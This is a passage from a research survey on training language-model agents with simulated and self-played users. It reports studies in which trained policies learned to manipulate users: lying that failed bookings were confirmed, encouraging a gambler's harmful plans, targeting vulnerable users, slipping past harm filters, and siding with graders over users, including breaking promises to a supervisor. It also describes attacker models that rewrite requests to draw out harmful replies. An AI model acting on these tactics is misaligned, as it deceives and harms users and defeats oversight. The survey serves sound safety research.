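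Suppose the right search tool gives a correct answer 80% of the time, the wrong tool 20%, and a guess 25%, and each search lowers the score of the helper that makes it by 0.05. If both helpers search, the group is right half the time and each helper scores 0.45. If the helper with the wrong tool guesses and hedges, the asker relies on the other helper, and the hedging helper scores 0.80. The helper with the right tool scores 0.75 by searching, compared with 0.25 if both guess. Neither gains by changing its choice, and with these numbers no other pair of fixed choices is stable. More generally, the useful outcome requires a good tool that is worth using despite the deduction, and another tool that is either clearly worse or not worth using.

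The effects of training persisted when the model worked alone. On medical questions with only the Wikipedia tool, the untrained model searched 97% of the time and scored 0.42 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. After training, it searched 18% of the time and scored 0.54. Its use of "answer" and "hedge" also matched its accuracy better. But on questions about obscure people and places, it searched too rarely, and its score with the Wikipedia tool fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

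Much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers added a label to the asker's prompt showing which helper had sent each reply. The helpers' stated confidence became a much poorer guide to accuracy, even though the weights, questions and reward rule were the same. The asker could now learn to trust the medical helper on medical questions whatever confidence it stated, so a helper lost little by sounding sure.

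Eisenstein and colleagues' setup had two advantages that training with a simulated customer usually lacks. The reward came from known correct answers, so the copies could not raise it just by agreeing with each other. The helpers had different search tools, which gave them access to different information. A self-played customer is given a hidden goal that the policy can't see, but the rest of its information comes from the same weights. The study used short factual questions and involved no human participants.

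*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) found gains in both cooperative and partly competitive games after ten rounds of self-play. It offers several guesses about why the models did not overfit to themselves. Ten rounds may have been too few, and stronger language models may be less prone to the problem. A model that has learned from the writing of many people may also behave like a varied population rather than a single partner. The game itself supplied the reward, which the paper notes is essential to such methods.

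### Opposed rewards

Another way to prevent collusion is to reward the two roles for opposite outcomes. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one model play both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make the defender respond harmfully or refuse something harmless. A separate safety model judges the result, and the rewards based on its judgement are equal and opposite for the two roles.

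The theory is similar to that of the competitive game at the start of this section. Suppose a plain refusal always scores 0 and harmful responses score below 0. The defender can then guarantee a score of at least 0 by refusing. If the two roles reach an equilibrium, where neither can improve by changing its strategy alone, no request can lower the defender's score below 0, so its responses are safe by the safety model's standard. Real training may never reach this equilibrium.

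Training against a changing opponent made the attacker's tactics more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using one tactic in 86% of its attempts, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. Self-play also made the defender more robust than training on a fixed set of attacks did. On one set of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model responded harmfully 16.9% of the time before training, 12.2% after training on fixed attacks, and 8.0% after self-play.

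Even in this setup, self-play could make the model worse at ordinary conversation. In one version, where the attacker and defender both reasoned privately before writing, the model's win rate on a test of general instructions fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary conversations to the training raised it to 38.1%. Liu and colleagues also had to reward the attacker for keeping the original intent of each request, and include harmless requests so that the defender couldn't win by refusing everything.

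This remedy doesn't transfer easily to customer service. A real customer wants the booking to succeed, so a simulated customer with the opposite reward would learn to be impossible to please. The policy might become more robust, but it would be trained on simulated customers who don't want its help.

### From small games to current models

The agents in Overcooked had no language, and the speakers in the picture game were tiny by current standards. Large language models have already learned much more about how people use words, and developers usually train them for fewer steps, often with a penalty for drifting, so they are less likely to invent a code from nothing. Obvious structural drift still happens, but it is probably the least serious danger because developers would see it in the transcripts. Jiang and colleagues' small models, for example, began to mix languages during self-play.

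Pragmatic drift is more likely to matter. It appeared even in captions written by people, so fluent language doesn't prevent it, and a large model has many more ways to give an ordinary phrase a special meaning. The experiment using kitchens with hidden recipes also suggests that varied practice won't remove such conventions when one side has information that the other needs. But neither experiment shows how quickly a large model would develop these conventions or whether they would become strong enough to confuse customers.

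The closest test on a current language model is SimRec, where one Qwen model played both shopper and recommender. A private shorthand between the two roles would explain the shopper's shorter feedback and the recommender's poor results on one of the two datasets, but both could also have occurred because the 4-billion-parameter model was bad at playing a shopper.

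## How a policy exploits an easy user

Training can go wrong even when the simulated user never changes, because the policy can come to rely on the user's habits. What it learns depends on how the user is too easy:

| The simulated user | The policy learns to | It doesn't learn to |
|---|---|---|
| volunteers details | act on the first message | notice what is missing and ask for it |
| leaks the answer | draw the answer out of the user | work the answer out |
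| accepts wrong work | finish quickly and sound sure | check its work and repair mistakes |
| never loses patience | repeat questions and write at length | judge what each question costs a person |
| phrases everything predictably | respond to certain wordings | understand the same request in other words |

The faults that Zhou and colleagues planted in simulated users for *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* include two of these habits. Their "front-loading" user states every requirement in its first two messages, including those that would normally emerge only as the work develops. A policy trained with this user would get no practice adapting to late requirements. Another user approves broken work and asks for the next item, so the policy never has to go back and fix anything.

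The simulated user's habits can also have opposite effects on how many questions the policy asks. A user who volunteers details gives the policy less reason to ask questions, while one with endless patience never penalizes it for asking too many. A policy trained with a user who does both may ask several unnecessary questions and still miss the important one.

### A booking example

Suppose that the Lisbon booking depends on one detail, such as whether the guest needs free cancellation. A correct booking earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Without the detail, the policy guesses right 30% of the time. Asking always gets the detail but costs 0.1. If the user volunteers it with probability v, the average rewards are:

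Never asking: v + (1 − v) × 0.3

Always asking: 1 − 0.1 = 0.90

| | User volunteers the detail | Never asking | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 90% of the time | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Real users | 30% of the time | 0.51 | 0.90 |

Training favours the policy that never asks because it scores 0.03 higher in simulation, even though it scores 0.39 lower with real users. Asking scores higher whenever v is below about 86%, so the simulated user needs to be only slightly too forthcoming to reverse which policy scores higher.

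A third policy would beat both by asking only when the detail is missing. It would earn 0.99 in simulation and 0.93 with real users. But the policy has to learn to notice when the detail is missing, and this simulated user omits it in only a tenth of conversations.

GRPO's reward scaling can make the problem worse. Suppose the simulated user volunteers the detail 70% of the time. Never asking then scores 0.79 on average and always asking scores 0.9, so asking is better even in simulation. But in groups of eight rollouts where four ask and four don't, all four that don't ask succeed anyway 39% of the time. They score 1 and the rollouts that ask score 0.9, and dividing by the small standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of +1 and −1. When a guess fails, the standard deviation is at least six times larger, which shrinks the penalty for failing. Averaged over all groups, the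 rollouts that don't ask get an advantage of about +0.19, so the update discourages asking. With this mix of rollouts, the volunteering rate above which training favors not asking falls from 86% to about 60%. Versions of GRPO that skip the division avoid this effect.

### Predictable wording

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a simulated user is too predictable. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from a different developer, as the user. The two training runs differed only in the user's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. It was 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other.

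The policy trained with the low-temperature user earned a higher reward and reached it sooner. It also kept its high scores on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its scores rose and then fell, dropping sharply on retail tasks after a peak at 600 to 700 training steps. The policy trained with the more random user earned less reward in training, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other policy.

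A higher training reward isn't by itself evidence of exploitation, because a less random user may be easier to learn from. The drop with GPT-4.1 is better evidence, because the same policy didn't get worse with DeepSeek-V3.2. Zeng and colleagues think the policy found phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek, although the experiment doesn't identify them. The reward came from a check of the final database, which can't detect extra hints. No people took part, so the experiment shows only a failure to transfer to another simulator.

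In their main result, Zeng and colleagues report that their best model succeeds on 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7% before training. They trained that model with the more random user, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing. Their own experiment shows that a model can score well with the user it trained with while getting worse with others, so the 79.5% may not hold with a different user.

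Developers can also raise the sampling temperature of a user played by the policy. That would vary the user's wording, but only among phrases the policy might have written. Zeng and colleagues regard raising the temperature as a first step and suggest using several models as users, along with varied personas and users who interrupt.

### Users who agree or give away the answer

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* reports that role-playing simulators accepted incorrect work and revealed the reference answer too early. The paper gives no rates for either fault. In its example of the first, an assistant proposes a badly flawed edit that a person would reject, but the simulated user accepts it and compliments the assistant.

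The paper describes the result as reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the task better. But compliments could not raise the reward directly in its experiments, because the reward depended on the finished document or the final mathematical answer. An agreeable user could still do harm by ending the conversation too soon or by not giving corrections the policy needed. A leak would raise the reward more directly, since the policy could copy the user's words into the document. Either fault could help explain why the editing policy did worse with a different simulated user, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

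A simulated user can also be easy because it asks for too little. In the mathematics task, the policy is a tutor who should guide a student instead of revealing the answer, but the reward checks only whether the final answer is right. After training with the further-trained user, the policy solved 29 of 200 test problems that the original model had failed. The paper attributes 62% of these to "direct problem solving". In one case, the student asked how to add up four values of a function, and the policy worked out the whole sum in its first reply. The student then ended the conversation, so the policy had no reason to check whether the student understood the answer.

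### When the same model grades the conversation

If the policy also plays the user and grades the conversation, the same weights produce the booking proposal, the user's acceptance and the score. When the assistant makes a false claim about the city tax, the simulated user and the judge miss it because they have learned the same error. The judge may also favour text written in the policy's own style.

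Self-preference is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers first may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for mixing self-preference with real differences in quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing a judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, even when those answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own, so using a close relative of the policy as the judge may not help.

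The size of the bias varies with the task. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges simply prefer text they find predictable. It compared a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that the judge found about equally predictable, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for coding but only 1.03 for health questions. The bias was stronger when judges recognised an output as their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that judge text about images, found signs of favouritism in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen-based models, but relatively little self-preference in GPT-4o.

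These studies compare answers from different models, but GRPO compares rollouts from one policy. Self-preference therefore affects training only if the judge favours some of those rollouts over others. For instance, it might prefer the ones most typical of its own style, and training would then make that style more common.

The closest test of a model as its own judge is in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, by Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write the next line of an everyday conversation between two people, and also used Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. The judge saw what the person had really written and gave the model's line two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity in meaning and one for completeness.

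Training with a judge raised the model's total score to about 1.4, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before writing. But the model became worse at predicting what people wrote. The average log-probability it gave to real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it. When two people compared 100 of the model's lines with the real ones, they preferred the untrained model's line 36.5% of the time. They never preferred a line from the judge-trained models, which had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies. They preferred the line from a model trained directly on human replies 47.25% of the time.

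The judge was easy to exploit even though it was given the right answer. Gandhi and colleagues did not try a different judge, though, so their result doesn't show whether shared weights made the problem worse. The trained model was writing a person's lines rather than an assistant's, so the experiment is a warning for any developer who wants to use such a judge to make a self-played user more realistic.

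Using a separate judge does not solve the problem either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a mental-health counsellor, using a separate judge model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. At first the policy wrote single replies to recorded conversations. Its reward kept rising, but its score on MindEval, an outside test of counselling conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 near the end of training. MindEval also relies on a judge model, but the decline appeared with all three judges the researchers used. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

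The researchers then had a DeepSeek model play the patient, with up to four counsellor replies in each rollout. They thought this might help because the judge could now detect repetition across the policy's replies. But the reward again kept rising while the MindEval score rose and then fell. Some of the policy's habits were the same as before, such as asking several questions at once. Retraining the judge to penalize the known habits also failed, because the policy developed mostly new ones. A real patient might have objected to some of these habits, but the researchers did not examine how the simulated patient responded to them.

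### Training with harder users

Replacing easy users with harder ones doesn't necessarily make the simulation more realistic. One of the faulty users in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* stays dissatisfied and keeps requesting corrections even when the work meets every requirement. If its approval determined the reward, good and bad rollouts would get similar scores, and GRPO would have little to learn from.

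Changing the size of the model that plays the user doesn't reliably set the difficulty. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy on τ²-bench retail tasks, with either the 20-billion or the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss as the user. After four passes through the tasks, each policy outperformed the other when tested with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 points for the smaller user and 8.8 for the larger. After eight passes, that pattern had disappeared. The policy trained with the larger user led by 3 points when tested with the smaller one, and the two policies tied at 44.1% with the larger one. These differences are within the variation between test rounds, and the researchers trained each policy only once.

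They then made users harder in a more controlled way. The larger gpt-oss model wrote the customer's messages as usual, but software replaced some sentences with the word "inaudible" before the policy saw them. For example, a customer might ask to return a water bottle, give the order number and request a refund to the original card. The policy would see the request and the refund instruction, but not the number. The customer doesn't know that anything was lost and answers normally if asked. Bao and colleagues hid each sentence with a probability of 0%, 20% or 40%, but never touched the opening message. These are the success rates for the 4-billion-parameter policy on τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant booking tasks:

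| Sentences hidden in training | τ²-bench, none hidden in test | τ²-bench, 40% hidden in test | ToolWOZ, none hidden in test | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| None | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Hiding sentences during testing lowered every policy's success rate, and training with hidden sentences did not reliably recover any of the loss. On τ²-bench, the policies trained this way were no better with incomplete messages and 7 to 9 points worse with complete ones. On ToolWOZ, the largest gain was 2.5 points, while repeated runs of one set-up differed by as much as 6.1 points. Mixing complete and incomplete messages, or hiding more sentences as training went on, also produced no gain beyond noise.

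The evidence for the 2-billion-parameter policy is less settled. When trained and tested on ToolWOZ with 40% of sentences hidden, it scored 62.1% in this comparison, slightly below the 63.7% for the policy trained with complete messages. The same kind of training scored 72.0% in a later comparison, where the researchers used separate tasks to choose the best saved version. The choice of procedure could therefore change which kind of training looks better for the smaller model.

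### Why more questions did not help

Telling the policy that replies might be incomplete made it ask for missing information five times as often on ToolWOZ, but its success rate hardly changed. Bao and colleagues took 150 conversations in which a needed detail seemed to have been lost, and continued each from that point in several ways. Restoring the lost message raised the reward by 11.0 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, while asking whenever anything was inaudible recovered 12%. A later audit confirmed that a required booking detail was missing in 105 of the 150 conversations, and in those a single request recovered 25% of the gain.

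The 4-billion-parameter policies seem to have trouble telling which details they lack. When asked to list the missing details, they named 62–65% of them, but also 53–58% of the details they had received. The larger gpt-oss model named 75% of the missing details and 2% of those it had received. These figures are only suggestive, because some of the labels behind them were wrong. They are relevant because the best policy in the booking example needed to notice when to ask.

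Training with complete messages also taught the policy to usually act without seeing the customer's answer. Before training, when the customer's "yes" to a proposed action was hidden, the 4-billion-parameter model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward checked only the final database, and the simulated customer nearly always agreed, so the policy had little to gain from waiting for an answer, even though a real customer might have said no.

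### Credit for individual turns

Harder users helped more when Bao and colleagues changed how training assigns credit. GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage, so a useful question and a failed search that the policy keeps repeating get equal credit. In their method, STAGPO, the policy writes a private note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is missing and what its latest tool calls returned. The algorithm finds turns from different rollouts of the same task whose notes describe the same situation, and compares what happened afterwards:

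A(turn) = A(rollout) + (G − Ḡ) / σ

A(rollout) is the usual GRPO advantage. G is the rollout's final reward, reduced by 5% for each remaining turn. Ḡ is the average of G over the matching turns, and σ is the standard deviation of the final rewards for that task. The added term is limited to between −3 and 3.

In the paper's worked example, three rollouts have found a restaurant but don't know the day. Two ask for the day and later book successfully, while the third books without it and fails. With Ḡ = 0.544 and σ = 0.5, the premature booking gets −1.09 on top of the −1 that its whole rollout receives. Ordinary GRPO would penalise every turn in the failed conversation equally.

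With 40% of sentences hidden in both training and testing, STAGPO raised success on ToolWOZ from 74.8% to 81.5% for the larger policy and from 72.0% to 76.8% for the smaller one. STAGPO first trained the model to imitate 33 of its own successful conversations. This step doesn't explain the gain, because the smaller policy scored only 62.5% when ordinary GRPO followed the same step. On τ²-bench, the larger policy's gain was within the noise.

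The larger policy did almost as well with incomplete messages, scoring 80.8%, when STAGPO trained it only with complete ones. Better credit assignment helped that policy much more than a harder user did. The smaller policy benefited from both, scoring 72.9% after training with complete messages and 76.8% after training with incomplete ones.

### Missing information and unrealistic manner

Bao and colleagues' customers were hard to serve only because part of what they said was missing; their messages were otherwise as clear and cooperative as before. An unrealistic manner is a different problem, because a curt, misspelled message can still contain everything the policy needs, and the policy can learn to read such messages with practice. When an order number never arrived, better reading can't recover it, and the policy has to ask for it, look it up or guess. Training may therefore be unable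 to regain some of the lost success. Bao and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the benefit that Suh and colleagues got from a learned simulator, because that simulator's messages reached the policy intact.

Developers can measure the two problems separately with the User-Sim Index. *OdysSim* (2026), which trains models to imitate human behaviour, reports a score of 91.5 on the information measure for one of its 4-billion-parameter simulators. That is slightly above the best simulator in the original comparison, but the score does not measure manner.

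Real users also leave things out differently from Bao and colleagues' software. They may not know that a detail matters, or may assume the assistant already has it, and they don't mark the gap with "inaudible". To capture some of this, Phan and colleagues train their simulators partly on people's own accounts of why they sent each message.

Harder users may help more when the request leaves out a detail that the policy can get by asking, as in the booking example. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues that rewrote precise requests as vague ones for training. The policy learned to ask for clarification only when necessary. It was rewarded for how proactive and personal it was as well as for finishing the task, so good questions probably earned more direct credit than in Bao and colleagues' ordinary GRPO runs.

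Hiding sentences would also work with a self-played user, and it would not require the model to be better at acting. It would stop the policy from relying on complete answers, but the user would still share the policy's style and beliefs.

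## How reward from simulated users can teach manipulation

A simulated user who accepts incorrect work lets a policy score well without doing the task. If that user also supplies the reward, the policy can raise its score by changing what the user believes or feels.

Manipulation here means raising the reward by changing a user's beliefs, feelings or choices in ways that don't serve the user. Like collusion, it doesn't require intent. Persuasion also changes beliefs, but it can do so with true and relevant reasons that the user is free to reject. For example, a booking agent persuades the Lisbon guest by pointing out that the cheapest room faces a nightclub, but manipulates the guest by falsely claiming that many people are trying to book the last room. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, through flattery, excessive agreement or silence about their mistakes. It usually doesn't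 change the user's opinion, but it becomes manipulation when the approval keeps someone on a harmful course.

### Why ratings reward it

Let o be what the user actually got, and s what the user believes and feels when the conversation ends. A program that checks the booking computes its reward from o, but a user can only rate the conversation from s:

R_check = f(o)

R_user = g(s)

Good results usually raise the simulated user's rating, because people who get what they wanted tend to give high ratings. But the policy can also raise the rating without a good result, for example by reporting a failed booking as confirmed. The training update reinforces both behaviours in the same way, so if lying is easier than fixing the booking, training favours lying.

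Developers already train models on simulated users' reactions. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) uses a simulated user to train a model for engagement in emotional support and appeals for charity. Phan and colleagues use their simulator's private thoughts as well as its messages. A coach turns these into notes on how the agent could have served the user better, and training moves the agent towards what it would have written after reading the notes. The method improved results with nine simulators that the agent had not trained with. The notes depend on what the simulated person thought at that moment, so a reply that left the person wrongly satisfied might go uncorrected.

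Some users are easier to influence than others, and a policy can gain by treating them differently. Suppose users give these ratings out of 10:

| | Honest reply | Manipulative reply |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable user | 6 | 9 |
| Other user | 7 | 2 |

If 2% of users are vulnerable, honesty with everyone earns an average reward of 6.98, and manipulating everyone earns 2.14. Manipulating only the vulnerable users earns 7.04, which is 0.06 more than honesty. But GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, and so the same user. When that user is vulnerable, manipulative rollouts beat honest ones by 3 points, and the update is as strong as it would be if every user were vulnerable. As long as the policy can tell the two kinds of user apart, the rarity of vulnerable users only slows the learning. If it can't, manipulation earns more reward than honesty only when the user is more than 62.5% likely to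 be vulnerable.

### Four kinds of conversation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn such behaviour. They trained it in four environments:

| Environment | The user's situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | to encourage the habit |
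| Booking-assistance | wants a booking, but the tool fails and the user can't see the error | to say the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action-advice | is unsure whether to try something risky | to leave out the risks |
| Political-questions | asks a question that reveals an opinion | to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta. A frozen copy of its starting weights wrote the user's later messages in all four environments. The copy also rated the assistant in every environment except action-advice, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. This setup is closer to self-play than most work on simulated users, though the researchers don't describe it as self-play.

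The rating model scored each reply on a 1-to-10 scale from the user's point of view. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest policy and treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the policy with KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Training conversations had only one or two turns. With up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

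Before training, the model was almost harmless except in some cases of action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling her pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan and suggested how to avoid getting caught.

When a copy of a safety-trained model plays the user, it can therefore reward replies that it would almost never write as an assistant. The researchers' prompts made the simulated users vulnerable, which helps explain why the copy's safety training didn't prevent this. Other parts of the set-up also favoured manipulation. The booking tool always failed, and action-advice users who took the risk had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The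 experiment shows that training can find and exploit such weaknesses, but not how common they are in real users.

Manipulation didn't require shared weights. The policy also learned to manipulate in the action-advice environment, where a model from another developer gave the ratings. Gemma 2 policies with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters learned harmful behaviour in these environments too.

### Two users in a hundred

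In therapy-talk, Williams and colleagues then made most users resistant, so that they did not rate the chatbot higher for encouraging their habits. Background notes described these users as independent and the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

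The word "gullible" might have made vulnerable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues in populations where half the users were vulnerable. In one version, vulnerable users liked red and resistant users liked blue. The policy learned to use the colours faster than it had learned to use the word "gullible". In another version, the researchers removed the background notes, and the opening messages gave only faint clues. The policy struggled to tell the users apart after one turn but did so easily after two.

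When both groups opened with identical messages, the policy could learn about a user only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with resistant users. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common vulnerable users are. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, where a policy that is unsure whether a user is vulnerable gains from manipulation only if the user is likely enough to be.

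### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed publicly available safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they made the models look better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Training without the safety examples had often left scores on these tests unchanged. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores matched those of the model before training.

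For the second remedy, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before the policy could learn from them. The researchers tried having it judge harm with a general question, a set of written principles and a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

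In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This happened even though GPT-4o-mini's input included the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. A question about the weather looks harmless by itself, so developers would also find this tactic harder to notice in transcripts.

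Asking the policy for its reasoning didn't help much either. When the researchers had it write private notes before replying, the notes almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. But the researchers used an extreme prompt to draw out these justifications, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its reply.

### Ratings from real people

These experiments involved no real users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Then 530 of the same people talked to versions with and without this training, not knowing which was which.

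People preferred the trained versions. A judge model rated those versions half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and encouraging emotional attachment). Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after accounting for length and other traits. Specific, tailored advice went with a larger increase, 4.88 points. Much of what people rewarded was therefore useful. The increase in sycophancy was far milder than anything in the simulated therapy conversations.

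The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant. These simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did, so replacing people with simulated users does not remove this incentive. GPT-4o was judging versions of a Llama model, so the result doesn't depend on the simulated user sharing weights with the model it judges.

### Pleasing the user or pleasing the grader

When a simulated user gives the reward, a policy that has learned to help users can behave identically to one that has learned to please its grader. The two may behave differently after training, when the users are real and don't give the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell them apart in coding tasks.

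The method gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy trains on invented documents in which graders prefer double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The other copy trains on documents where the preferences are reversed. The researchers then compare how often each copy uses double marks:

gap = rate(grader prefers double, user prefers single) − rate(grader prefers single, user prefers double)

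A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the user. The main results use a logarithmic version of the gap, which still shows changes when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

The method was applied to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. The model's choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against developers, changed comparatively little.

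The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that graders reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

These were coding tasks without simulated users. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. But ordinary chat does resemble training in which the model talks with simulated users who give the reward. A model trained this way might treat real customers as graders to please, though nobody has tested this.

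Self-play could make it easier for the policy to get high ratings, because the grader has the same preferences as the policy. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, found that models could adapt their answers to a judge when told which model was judging. A policy trained on its own ratings may adapt without being told, since training would reinforce whatever answers that judge rates highly.

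### Would the tactics work on people?

A policy that learns to manipulate a simulated user that it plays itself may learn tricks that work only on models. The best evidence for this comes from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5 tried to change people's minds about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". After each message, people reported how much they agreed with the claim. About half barely changed their level of agreement. The others shifted early and then moved part of the way back.

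The researchers then replaced the people with simulated ones. Two of the simulators were language models with ordinary prompts. A third kept its beliefs in a separate probability model and used a language model only to interpret arguments and write replies. To test how easily each could be swayed, the researchers had one persuader only repeat that the claim was true, or that it was false. This repetition changed the beliefs of both prompted models more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, it moved a simulated person's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03.

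The choice of simulated person also changed which persuader looked best. Among six persuaders, bare repetition ranked second with one prompted model and first with the other, but last with the probability model. The study included no test of bare repetition on people, but it seems very unlikely to beat most leading models' arguments. A policy rewarded for persuading a prompted model might therefore learn to repeat itself. Moore and colleagues warn against using such simulators as training targets for this reason, but they didn't train any persuaders.

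*Ψ-Bench* (2026) found closer agreement between people and simulated users. It had one model debate people, and then debate simulated users based on profiles those people had written. A judge model scored the persuader on three measures, giving it 7.85, 4.81 and 4.94 with people, and 7.50, 4.47 and 4.77 with the simulated users. But this comparison covered only one persuader and used a judge's scores instead of changes in belief, so it can't show whether a tactic learned in simulation would work on people.

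Whether a tactic transfers to people probably depends on what it exploits. Bare repetition seems to exploit a quirk of prompted models. Lying about a failed booking exploits missing information, so it would also mislead a real customer who can't see the error. Flattery also seems likely to transfer, since people and GPT-4o's imitations of them rewarded it about equally. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's judgements led models to mislead their human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Self-play could therefore produce some tactics that work on people and some that don't, and the transcripts alone may not show which are which.

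If the self-played user has live weights, its resistance to these tactics can also rise or fall during training. The policy's tactics could then become more extreme even if they don't work on people, or they could fade because the simulated user became harder to fool. No experiment here tests either possibility.

### Harm after the last turn

A simulated user exists only during the conversation, so training can include later regret only if someone also simulates what happens next. The Lisbon guest who accepted a noisy room would discover the noise in May, but the rollout ended when the guest said yes. A simulated aftermath can also be wrong. The action-advice environment included one in which risks always turned out well, which taught the policy to encourage risky behaviour.

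Ratings from real people are often short-sighted too. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants rated conversations of a few minutes, and Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits rewarded in these ratings may be harmful in the long run. But a company with real customers can look for later complaints or cancellations, and real customers can refuse to buy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes, and its title suggests that simulated customers don't refuse. If pressure never drives a simulated customer away, training does less to discourage it.

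Some harm also builds up too slowly for any single rating to capture. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability but don't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. It ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy. More sycophancy led more users into severe false beliefs. The users were mathematical models, so the result doesn't measure the danger to people, but it shows how repeated agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. A short rollout would end before most of that harm occurred.

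### Weaknesses that the simulated user lacks

A simulated user can also be too hard to manipulate. A tactic that earns no reward from such a user is less likely to spread in training. But if developers use the same kind of user to test a policy that learned the tactic elsewhere, for instance from real customers' ratings, the tactic will look ineffective.

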